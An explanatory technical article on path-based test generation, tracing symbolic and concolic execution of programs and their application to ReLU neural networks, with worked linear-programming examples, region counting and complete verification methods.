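# Systematic path-based test generation for deep neural networks

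## Program paths, neural networks and rare failures

In systematic path-based test generation, a software tester works through the different paths a computation can take and calculates an input for each one, rather than drawing inputs at random. The method was first developed for ordinary programs, where a path is the sequence of branches a run takes at each "if". Researchers have since applied it to deep neural networks, the layered numerical functions behind image classifiers and language models. It is attractive in both settings because some failures occur on so few inputs that random testing has almost no chance of finding them.

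A very short program, taken from a 2012 article in ACM Queue by Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar, is enough to show the difficulty:

```
int foo(int x) {
    int y = x + 3;
    if (y == 13) abort();   // error
    return 0;
}
```

The input x is a 32-bit integer, so it has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, and the program crashes only when x = 10. A tester who draws x uniformly at random has a 2⁻³² chance of triggering the crash on each try, and after a million tries the chance of having triggered it is about 0.02 per cent. Someone who reads the code can find the crash by solving x + 3 = 13 in their head, and symbolic execution automates this kind of reasoning.

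### Running a program on symbols

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of values. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) set out the rules. If the input x is the symbol α, then y holds the formula α + 3 after the first line of the program above. At the "if", the executor cannot determine whether α + 3 equals 13, because α could be any value.

King's answer was to store a *path condition* alongside the values of the variables. The path condition is the conjunction of all the branch conditions that an input must satisfy to follow the path so far, and it starts as "true". At a branch with condition q, the executor checks whether the path condition implies q or not-q. If it implies either, only one side of the branch is possible and the run takes that side. If it implies neither, the run forks into two copies. One adds q to its path condition and takes the "then"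 side, and the other adds not-q and takes the "else" side. The short program forks once and ends with two paths. The path with condition α + 3 = 13 crashes, and the path with condition α + 3 ≠ 13 returns 0.

King pointed out that each completed path in the resulting tree has at least one ordinary input that follows it, and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths. The paths therefore divide the inputs into classes that do not overlap, and one symbolic run covers every input in its class. In this example, 4.3 billion inputs fall into two classes. The method's efficiency depends on having far fewer classes than inputs.

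King's group at IBM had begun work on EFFIGY in early 1973, and King (1975) described the system in an earlier paper. *SELECT*, another experimental system of the period, was also meant to fall between automated proof and ad hoc debugging. King acknowledged that most programs contain loops that make the tree infinite, and that no machine can decide every branch condition, even for a modest programming language. EFFIGY handled only integers, and it let the user choose which side of a fork to follow.

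### Concolic testing

Thirty years later a new generation of tools got round some of these limits by running the program on a real input and recording the symbolic conditions alongside. Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005), in *CUTE*, gave the method its name, "concolic", from "concrete" and "symbolic". They credit Larson and Austin with the first combination of the two kinds of execution, and Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, with the step that makes it a generator of new tests. The loop runs as follows:

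1. Run the program on some concrete input, say x = 0.
2. Record the path condition of that run, here x + 3 ≠ 13.
3. Negate a branch: keep the conditions that precede it and reverse the condition at the branch itself. This gives x + 3 = 13.
4. Hand the result to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist. It returns x = 10.
5. Run the program on the new input. If it does not fail, its path condition supplies new branches to negate.

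One negated branch and one solver call reach a crash that random testing would need billions of tries to hit.

The concrete run also helps when the solver can't handle a condition. Godefroid and Sen's group gave the example of a program that first tests whether x·x·x > 0 and, if so, crashes when x > 0 and y = 10. A solver limited to linear arithmetic can't handle the cube, and a purely symbolic tool would stop there. DART leaves the condition out and continues along whichever branch the program takes for the actual value of x. About half of all random starting values of x are positive, and from any of those the solver can easily satisfy the remaining condition, y = 10. Leaving out a condition makes the search incomplete, because the program may then take a different path from the one DART predicted. DART still raises no false alarms, because every failure it reports happened in an actual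 run.

DART took seven runs and less than a second to find a failure in a toy air-conditioning controller. The controller fails only if it receives message 3 and then message 0, and two random 32-bit integers match that sequence with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. At a million tries per second, random testing would take more than half a million years on average to find the failure.

CUTE extended the method to programs with pointers, and its developers found two previously unknown errors in SGLIB, a C library of data structures. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) introduced SAGE, a Microsoft tool that works directly on machine code and brought the method to industrial scale. A symbolic run over hundreds of millions of instructions is slow, so SAGE generates as many new inputs as it can from each run by negating every condition on the path in turn. Suppose a program crashes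 only on the four characters "bad!", which it checks one at a time. Starting from "good", a single symbolic run yields four conditions and four new inputs: "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Repeating the step reaches "bad!" within 16 paths, though there are again 2³² possible inputs. SAGE chooses which input to expand next based on how much new code each one executes, an early use of a coverage criterion to guide a search.

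The method also worked on real software. In 2007 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursor files. Extensive random fuzzing (testing with random changes to valid files) had missed it. SAGE started from an ordinary cursor file, recorded 341 branch conditions over about 10,000 input bytes, and produced a crashing file after 7,706 tests and about seven and a half hours on one processor core. In *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar report over 400 machine-years of such testing between 2007 and 2012, and credit SAGE with a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. These are the developers' own figures, but the share is more striking because SAGE usually ran after the other tools.

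Even in ordinary software, the search is almost never complete, partly because the number of paths grows explosively. When DART's developers tested an implementation of a security protocol against one model of an attacker, DART needed 5 runs to explore exchanges of one message, 85 for two messages and 6,260 for three. With four messages, it took 328,459 runs to reach an error. Solvers and symbolic executors are also imprecise on some operations. The SAGE team lists floating-point arithmetic among them, and this makes up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

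### A neural network read as a program

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, from input to output, with no loops. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron takes the outputs a₁, …, aₙ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and so obtains

u = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

The neuron then applies an activation function to u. The most common choice in the networks discussed here is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each *label* (a category the network can assign), and the answer is the label with the highest score. Many classifiers finish with a softmax, which rescales the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, without changing which one is highest.

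In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed DeepCheck, a tool that applies symbolic execution to these networks. Their main example is a network that takes a handwritten digit as 784 pixel values, passes them through four layers of ten neurons, and labels 92 per cent of images correctly. They named three obstacles. First, networks typically have no branching, so every input goes through the same additions and multiplications, and there seems to be just one path and no branch condition to negate. Second, networks are highly non-linear, and solvers for non-linear constraints are poorly developed. Third, networks have thousands of neurons, far more than symbolic tools can handle. Building the condition for just one path can take considerable time, and even a condition with a single unknown can strain a modern solver.

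The ReLU removes the first obstacle, since max(0, u) is the same as "if u > 0 return u, else return 0". Each neuron becomes a branch, and a path through the network becomes an *activation pattern*, the list of which neurons are active and which are inactive. The ReLU also eases the second obstacle, because once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and the remaining computation is linear. Treating ReLUs as branches doesn't reduce the network's size, and it doesn't help with networks built from smooth activation functions, which don't branch.

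Translating a network into "if" statements tends to hide another difference between networks and programs. In the short program above, taking the branch that leads to the crash reveals the bug. Every path through a classifier ends in a label instead of a crash, and something outside the network has to determine whether the label is wrong.

Test generation also needs an *oracle*, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. SAGE could treat any crash or illegal memory access as a failure, whatever the program was for. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes the lack of an oracle as an especially stubborn problem for learned systems, because people build them to answer questions whose answers they do not already know. A solver can generate many new images, but it cannot determine what they depict. Testers therefore usually start with an image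 that the network labels correctly and change it too slightly to alter the correct label. If the network's answer changes anyway, the new image is an *adversarial example*. Gopinath and colleagues show one in which blackening a single pixel changes the network's answer from "3" to "8". This oracle is easy to apply and needs no human judge, but it works only for inputs close to ones that somebody has already labelled.

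Testing the code of deep-learning libraries differs from testing a trained model, because a model can mislabel images even when the library it runs on has no bugs. *PathFinder*, the concolic tool from *Lightweight Concolic Testing via Path-Condition Synthesis for Deep Learning Libraries* (2025), tests library code and found 61 crash bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

### Finding, estimating and proving

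A tester with an oracle can try to find a failure, estimate how often failures occur, or prove that there are none. People often conflate these aims.

The second also requires a stated input distribution. The *failure probability* p is the chance that an input drawn from this distribution makes the system fail, so p depends on both the distribution and the system. For the short program, p is 2⁻³² if x is uniform over all 32-bit integers. If users only pass it whole numbers from 1 to 100, each equally often, p is 1 in 100. If they never pass it 10, p is zero. The code and the bug are the same in all three cases, and concolic testing returns x = 10 in each, so its result doesn't distinguish between them.

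The literature on safety-critical machines such as aircraft and cars separates these tasks more carefully than the literature on neural networks does. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, which engineers call falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure p, which it describes as important for certification. The survey covers black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. The simplest is *black-box sampling*, which draws inputs, checks the outputs and counts the failures.

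*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) rightly criticizes falsification for tending to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, so a hundred reported failures may all be the same one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that estimating p also accomplishes the other two tasks, because the procedure finds failures and their likelihoods along the way. This is true only if the sampler finds failures, or at least signs of them. The short program returns 0 on every input except one, so its outputs can't guide a black-box method toward that input.

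Both of those papers associate white-box methods, which look inside the system, with proof. Concolic testing is a white-box method that mostly finds bugs but can sometimes provide a proof. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen showed that a DART search has three possible outcomes. It can report a real bug, it can run forever, or it can run out of paths without having fallen back on concrete values in a way that might hide a bug. In the last case, no input causes a failure. This is what happened with the air-conditioning controller when it received only one message. DART covered every path in six runs, which amounts to a proof that no single message can make the controller fail. A random tester would have had to try all 2³² messages to establish the same result.

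For large programs the third outcome is normal, and somebody eventually stops the search. A stopped search proves nothing about the paths it did not reach. It also does not show that p is small, because paths can contain very different numbers of inputs. In the short program, one path contains a single input and the other contains 4,294,967,295. A tester who has explored half the paths may therefore have covered nearly every input or almost none.

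## Turning a network's path into constraints

A ReLU network's computation is linear once the activation pattern is fixed, so the path condition of any input consists entirely of linear inequalities. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) turned these inequalities into a linear program and used it to build what they describe as the first concolic testing method for neural networks. A *linear program* is the problem of minimizing a linear expression over real numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

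### Patterns and regions

Let u be a neuron's value before the ReLU (its pre-activation) and v the value after it. Sun and colleagues call a neuron active if v = u and inactive otherwise, so a neuron with u = 0 is active. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count it as inactive, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, exclude inputs where u = 0 from every region. The choice doesn't affect the network's output, because the ReLU gives zero either way, but it causes some trouble when a solver returns points where u = 0.

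All the inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*, on which the network computes one linear function plus a constant. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some define a region by its pattern, as here, and others only by the function that the network computes, so two patterns with the same function can count as one region. Their example network, with two inputs and six neurons, has seven regions under the first kind of definition and as few as three under the second.

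The pattern is more useful for test generation because, as Hanin and Rolnick show, the region belonging to a pattern is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Regions defined by the function alone may not be convex. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat surface, and the pattern specifies which side the region is on. Within the remaining piece, every neuron in the second layer is a linear function of the inputs and makes another flat cut, and so on through the network. The final region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex and a linear program can describe it.

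A small network from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, shows the second layer at work. It has two inputs and no biases. The pre-activations of its three first-layer neurons, here labelled A, B and C, are

A = 4x₁ + x₂,  B = −2x₂,  C = −x₁ + x₂.

One neuron in the second layer, D, has the pre-activation

D = 3·max(0, A) + 6·max(0, B) − 5·max(0, C).

At the input (0, 1) the first layer gives A = 1, B = −2 and C = 1, so A and C are active and B is not. Along this path the first ReLU passes on 4x₁ + x₂, the second passes on zero and the third passes on −x₁ + x₂. Substituting gives

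D = 3(4x₁ + x₂) − 5(−x₁ + x₂) = 17x₁ − 2x₂,

which is −2 at (0, 1), so D is inactive. The path condition up to this point is therefore 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, −2x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and 17x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0. The formula for D holds only while A, B and C keep their signs. With other signs D would be a different linear function of the same two inputs.

### The linear program

Nobody has to do this substitution by hand. Sun and colleagues make every u and every v a variable of the linear program, along with the inputs, and let the solver work out how they depend on each other. The constraints come from running the network on a *seed*, the concrete input from which the search starts:

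- For every neuron, u = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + b, where v₁, …, vₙ are the outputs of the previous layer, or the inputs themselves in the case of the first layer.
- If the neuron was active on the seed, u ≥ 0 and v = u.
- If the neuron was inactive on the seed, u ≤ 0 and v = 0.

The constraints are linear because the weights and biases are known numbers, so no variable is multiplied by another. Limits on the inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, are also linear. Sun and colleagues write u < 0 for an inactive neuron, but linear-programming solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so in practice the condition becomes u ≤ 0, or u ≤ −0.001 if the tester wants a margin. The inputs that satisfy all the constraints make up the seed's linear region and its boundary.

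A tester can use this program to look for an input that follows the seed's path and has some extra property. In DeepCheck, Gopinath and colleagues do this by holding all but one or two pixels at their original values, which reduces each neuron's condition to an inequality in one or two unknowns. They then require the label to change while the pattern stays the same.

A test generator leaves the seed's path by flipping a neuron, which corresponds to negating a branch in a program. To flip a neuron in layer k, Sun and colleagues keep the seed's sign constraints for every layer before k and reverse the constraint on the chosen neuron. They drop the constraints on later layers, which cannot affect this neuron's pre-activation. For the small network above, activating D from the seed (0, 1) means keeping the three conditions on A, B and C and replacing the fourth with 17x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0.

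The method also leaves the other neurons in layer k unconstrained, which differs slightly from program testing. If a network is written out as code, the neurons in a layer run one after another, so strict branch negation would hold fixed every neuron computed earlier in the same layer. Which neurons those are depends only on the arbitrary order of the code. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other, so leaving them free gives the solver more possible solutions with no downside.

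Many inputs typically satisfy the flipped constraints, but the usual oracle works only for inputs close to a labelled one, so the program minimises the distance to the seed.

This is where the choice of distance matters, because the objective has to be linear too. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. Written as a maximum of absolute values it does not look linear, but one extra variable d takes care of that. For each coordinate i, with s the seed, add the two constraints

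xᵢ − sᵢ ≤ d and sᵢ − xᵢ ≤ d,

and then minimise d. The smallest d that the constraints allow is the L∞ distance. For an image of 784 pixels this costs 1,568 short inequalities.

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The points within a given L∞ distance of a seed form a square (in higher dimensions, a cube), which linear inequalities can describe because its sides are flat. The points within a given L2 distance form a disc, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly, so a linear program can't use L2. Solvers for quadratic objectives handle L2 well, but they are a different tool. There is also no strong reason to think L2 would be the better measure for images. Sun and colleagues say that there is no consensus on which distance to use and that the answer probably depends on the problem.

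In the small network, the nearest input to (0, 1) in L∞ distance that makes D active is roughly (0.105, 0.895), which differs from (0, 1) by 2/19 in each coordinate.

### A two-neuron example

An even smaller network is enough to show a whole search, including the part where it goes wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer with two neurons:

u₁ = x₁ − x₂,  u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.98.

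With v₁ and v₂ as the values after the ReLU, the output is

y = 1 + v₁ − 200·v₂,

and the network fails if y is below 0. The second neuron is active only when both inputs are close to 1, and its weight of −200 means that it has a drastic effect when it is.

Each neuron can be on or off, which gives four patterns, and all four occur:

| u₁ | u₂ | Where | Output y | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
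| active | inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.98 | 1 + x₁ − x₂ | none |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.98 | 1 | none |
| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.98 | 397 − 199x₁ − 201x₂ | yes |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.98 | 397 − 200x₁ − 200x₂ | yes |

A tester would not have this table, of course. The tester has the network and a seed, say (0.6, 0.3).

Running the seed gives pre-activations u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = −1.08, so the pattern is (active, inactive). The output is y = 1.3, which is not a failure.

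A failure on the same path must satisfy the path constraints x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1.98 ≤ 0, as well as the failure condition 1 + x₁ − x₂ < 0. The first and third contradict each other, so the solver finds no solution, which proves that no input in the region fails. A search like DeepCheck's, which keeps the seed's activation pattern, therefore cannot find this network's bug from this seed.

**Flip the second neuron.** There are no earlier layers to preserve, and u₁ is free because it sits in the same layer. The program is to minimise d subject to

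x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.98,
−d ≤ x₁ − 0.6 ≤ d,
−d ≤ x₂ − 0.3 ≤ d,
0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

Since x₁ can't exceed 1, x₂ must be at least 0.98, which is 0.68 away from the seed's 0.3. Moving x₁ to 1 changes it by only 0.4, so d = 0.68 and the nearest point is (1, 0.98).

Running the new input gives u₁ = 0.02, u₂ = 0 and an output of y = 1.02. The search has reached the rare branch, but the network has not failed.

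This happens because a ReLU network is continuous, so its output doesn't jump at the border between two regions. Minimising the distance puts the new input at that border, where the old and new regions' formulas agree. The old formula, 1 + x₁ − x₂, also gives 1.02 at (1, 0.98). A minimum-distance flip therefore tests the new region only where it behaves like the old one. Requiring a margin, say u₂ ≥ 0.001, moves the point further into the new region, to (1, 0.981), and lowers y to 0.819, which is still not a failure.

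**Add the failure condition.** The run at (1, 0.98) also showed that u₁ is active there, so the tester can fix the whole new pattern as (active, active) and write the output as a linear function of the inputs:

y = 1 + (x₁ − x₂) − 200(x₁ + x₂ − 1.98) = 397 − 199x₁ − 201x₂.

The condition y < 0 becomes 199x₁ + 201x₂ > 397. With x₁ at its maximum of 1, any x₂ above 198/201, or about 0.98507, satisfies this. The point (1, 0.986) qualifies, and running the network on it gives u₁ = 0.014, u₂ = 0.006 and y = −0.186. This is a real failure, only 0.006 from the input that passed.

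A search for failures should include the failure condition among its constraints. For a classifier, this condition is a set of comparisons between scores, which are linear in the inputs along a fixed path. Gopinath and colleagues pick a wrong label and require its score to exceed all the others. For handwritten digits, there are nine wrong labels to try.

Flipping a neuron requires constraints only up to that neuron's layer, but the output depends on every layer, so to add a failure condition the tester must fix the sign of every neuron in the network. The signs from the concrete run are a sensible choice, as they were for u₁ here, but a failure may occur with a different combination.

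Sun and colleagues keep the two steps separate. Their linear program only finds inputs that reach branches, and an oracle then judges those inputs. They present this as a strength, and it is a reasonable design for a tool that has to serve many coverage criteria, because the tests don't depend on any particular notion of failure. But it can miss failures. In the two-neuron network, their tool, DeepConcolic, would mark the second neuron as covered at (1, 0.98) and would not need to return to it.

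### Flips that cannot be made

If we add a third neuron to the example, with u₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, it is active on every input, because both inputs are at least 0 and so u₃ is at least 0.5. Flipping it would require x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5, so the solver returns "infeasible" and there is no test to run.

Infeasible flips are common because neurons constrain each other. In the six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues, one first-layer neuron computes y, the second input, and another computes −y, so the two can never both be active. Inputs can produce only seven of the 64 combinations of active and inactive neurons. A coverage score that counted all 64 as targets could not exceed 11 per cent.

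An infeasible result can still be useful. If the linear program that requires u₃ to be inactive is infeasible, this proves that u₃ is always active, which a million random inputs could only suggest. The proof holds for every input because u₃ is in the first layer, so the program has no earlier signs to hold fixed. For a neuron deeper in the network, infeasibility proves only that the neuron can't take the required sign while the earlier signs are held fixed.

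Neuron D in the small network from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* shows that a neuron can be impossible to switch off from one seed and still be inactive at other inputs. At the input (0, −1), the first layer gives A = −1, B = 2 and C = −1, so only B is active, and D reduces to 6 × (−2x₂) = −12x₂, which equals 12. To make D inactive while B stays active, x₂ would have to be positive and negative at once, so the flip is impossible from this seed. But D is inactive at (0, 1), where the first layer has different signs.

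Hanin and Rolnick describe the geometry of the boundaries on which neurons switch. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a single flat surface. A deeper neuron's boundary is flat inside each region defined by the earlier layers, but it can bend wherever it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. It may not enter some regions at all, and trying to flip the neuron from a seed in one of those regions has to fail.

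Sun and colleagues write that the linear program is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs whenever one exists. This is true for pairs consistent with the signs the program has fixed. When a flip fails, a tester can try another seed, or flip an earlier neuron first and start again from the new input. Proving that a deep neuron can never switch would require ruling out every combination of earlier signs, and any sizable network has far too many to check.

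The case u = 0 also matters in the D example. With non-strict inequalities, only one input satisfies all the constraints for the flip from (0, −1). That input is (0, 0), where every neuron in the network has a pre-activation of zero. A solver will return it, even though D is not negative there and is still active by Sun and colleagues' definition. Requiring D ≤ −0.001 instead removes this spurious solution.

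### Running the solver's answer

Even a solution well away from such corner cases is only a prediction of what the network will do. The linear program treats the network as equations in real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that this rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A neuron that adds these three inputs and then subtracts 0.6 therefore gets a tiny positive value in the first order and exactly zero in the second.

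Such errors are tiny, but they can change whether a neuron switches on, because a minimum-distance flip puts its answer at the switching boundary. Solvers also accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance. If one returned x₂ = 0.9799999 in the two-neuron example, u₂ would be −0.0000001, and the neuron that was supposed to switch on would stay off.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, measured how far a running network can deviate from its equations. When they changed a single pixel of an image by at most a millionth, the output scores fluctuated irregularly. Every ReLU kept its sign, so accumulated rounding caused the fluctuations, not a change of path. They also ran the same network through five implementations of its convolutional layers, on ordinary processors and graphics cards, and the numerical errors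 differed between implementations. A borderline input may therefore fail on one machine and pass on another.

A tester can easily fix this by running the network on every input the solver returns and relying on the network's actual output. Concolic testing already does this as part of its loop. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) describes a solved input only as "intended" to take the new branch. The run should use the input in the form that the deployed system would receive. Suppose the two inputs of the example were pixels, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and divided by 255. The failing value 0.986 would round to 251/255, where y is about 0.15 and the network no longer fails. At the next pixel value up, 252/255, y is about −0.64 and the network fails again.

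Competitions between verification tools have faced the same problem. Until recently, the organisers of the main one accepted a claimed counterexample if it violated the specification's limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) points out that, under this rule, one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could be marked correct. For 2026 the organisers run each counterexample through a reference implementation and require it to meet the specification with no tolerance. They concede that borderline cases remain, because a different implementation might give a different verdict.

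The tester can check an input that the solver returns by running the network on it, but cannot use this check when the solver reports that no such input exists. Jia and Rinard's main experiment exploits this gap. They used MIPVerify, a tool that passes a network's constraints to the commercial solver Gurobi and is supposed to find an adversarial example within a given distance of an image whenever there is one. They darkened an image until the tool could only just certify it as safe, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and then randomly adjusted the pixels by up to two ten-millionths. For each of the five implementations, they obtained an image that the network misclassified even though the tool had reported that no such image existed.

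The researchers deliberately made these inputs borderline, so the result is weak evidence of how often a solver errs on ordinary images. It does mean that proving a flip infeasible is a proof about the equations, which carries over to the running network only if there is some margin.

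## How many paths there are and how far exact solvers get

A linear program like the one in the previous section checks one activation pattern at a time, so the time needed to check a whole network depends on how many patterns it has. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. If the network has only a few inputs, almost none of these combinations can occur.

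### Counting the regions

With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and the regions are the pieces that these lines cut the plane into. The first line makes two pieces. The tenth line crosses at most nine earlier ones, so it has at most ten segments, each of which cuts an existing piece in two. In general, the kth line adds at most k pieces, so 100 neurons make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions, all of which a tester could check in minutes.

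For any number of inputs, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the count from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. One layer of n neurons on d inputs has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n.

Additional layers can greatly raise this number, because a layer can fold its input. For example, two ReLUs can turn an input x between 0 and 1 into 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Both x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 give 0.4, so a neuron in the next layer that switches at 0.4 does so at two places in the original input. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, divide the interval into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons could make at most 21.

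Montúfar and colleagues use this kind of folding to show that, for suitable weights, L layers of n neurons on d inputs have at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, when n is a multiple of d. If the 100 neurons of the first example sit in ten layers of ten, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ regions instead of 5,051.

These weights are carefully chosen, and training doesn't seem to produce similar ones. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under certain conditions on the weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most (TN)^d/d!, where N is the number of neurons and T is a constant. They expect the total to be about N^d/d!, whatever the depth. A neuron creates many boundaries only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times, which requires very steep slopes or a bias tuned to the right level. Both are rare in networks with random weights.

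Hanin and Rolnick's experiments support this. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. They trained such networks to memorise arbitrary labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help, and the number of regions rose only slightly. The proof assumes that slopes stay bounded, which training doesn't guarantee, and the networks were small. Still, the results are good evidence that depth alone doesn't make the number of paths explode.

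Input dimension d is a bigger problem because it is the exponent. ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 neurons and five inputs per network, for which N^d/d! is about 20 billion. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, even the one-layer formula gives 2ⁿ, which counts every possible pattern. DeepCheck's digit classifier has 784 inputs and 40 neurons, so the limit is about a trillion patterns. For a single layer of 1,000 neurons on the same images, the limit is about 10³⁰¹. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines and planes through the input space, and note that their counting procedure slows down as the dimension rises.

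### Searching many patterns at once

A *complete verifier* takes a network, a region of inputs and a property. Given enough time, it either finds an input in the region that violates the property or proves that there is none. It doesn't have to visit the patterns one by one.

The verifier's first advantage is that the region is often small. If each pixel of an image can change only slightly, the pre-activations of many neurons keep the same sign throughout the region, and the verifier can fix those signs in advance. Only the *undecided* neurons, whose pre-activation might be positive or negative within the region, can create different paths.

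Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays deciding whether a neuron is active or inactive. It treats the neuron's pre-activation u and output v as separate variables and at first lets them violate v = max(0, u). It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. It often finds a solution, or proves that none exists, without splitting most neurons. Its successor, Marabou, builds on the same approach.

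A mixed-integer encoding gives each undecided neuron a binary variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If u lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, the constraints are

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ u,  v ≤ U·z,  v ≤ u − L·(1 − z).

Setting z = 1 forces v = u, and setting z = 0 forces v = 0. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can search over the binary variables. Tighter bounds L and U make this search easier, and a neuron needs no binary variable if the sign of u is fixed.

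The strongest current tools use *branch and bound*. The verifier calculates a limit on how bad the output could be across a group of many patterns at once. If that limit is acceptable, the verifier discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group on one undecided neuron and repeats the calculation for each half.

### One bound and one split

A small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

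u₁ = x₁ + x₂,  u₂ = x₁ − x₂,  u₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The output is y = 2.2 − v₁ − v₂ − 0.1·v₃, and the network fails if y is below 0.

The first neuron's pre-activation lies between 0 and 2, so v₁ = u₁ everywhere. The other two lie between −1 and 1 and are undecided. For an undecided neuron, the verifier replaces the ReLU's bent graph with a straight upper limit that joins its two ends, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes:

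v ≤ U(u − L)/(U − L).

Here this gives v₂ ≤ (u₂ + 1)/2 and v₃ ≤ (u₃ + 1)/2. Substituting both limits into the output gives

y ≥ 1.7 − 1.55x₁ − 0.55x₂.

The right-hand side is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals −0.4, which neither rules out a failure nor proves that one exists. The network's actual output there is 0.1, which is not a failure. The difference comes entirely from the second neuron. At that point u₂ is 0, so v₂ is also 0, but the straight-line limit allows v₂ to be 0.5.

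So the verifier splits the second neuron. If it is active, v₂ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, and

y ≥ 2.2 − 2.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ ≥ 0.1.

If it is inactive, v₂ = 0, and

y ≥ 2.2 − 1.05(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0.1.

Both halves are safe, so the network never fails on this square.

The verifier needed only two bounds and never had to fix the third neuron's sign. A path-by-path proof would need four linear programs, one for each activation pattern that occurs on the square. If a thousand more neurons were undecided but together changed the output by less than 0.1, the same two bounds would still be enough, even though there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many sign combinations.

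With 2.05 in place of 2.2, both bounds would fall to −0.05 at (1, 1). The network would also output y = −0.05 on that input, so the verifier would have found a real failure.

In larger networks one split is rarely enough, and repeated splits form a tree. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes each point in the tree as a partial assignment of active and inactive signs, which is a path with most of its branches undecided. In the worst case the tree still grows exponentially, so the order of the splits matters a great deal. In the example, splitting the third neuron first would not have resolved the verifier's problem with the second.

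α,β-CROWN, which won the latest verification competition, runs this search on graphics cards. Instead of solving a full linear program at each step, it passes linear bounds through the network. An undecided ReLU also needs a lower limit, and any line v ≥ αu with α between 0 and 1 is valid, so the tool adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part of the method carries the sign constraints from earlier splits into the bounds. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer encoding.

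### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A given activation pattern is easy to check with one linear program, but finding the right pattern is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that at least one of the three alternatives in every clause is true.

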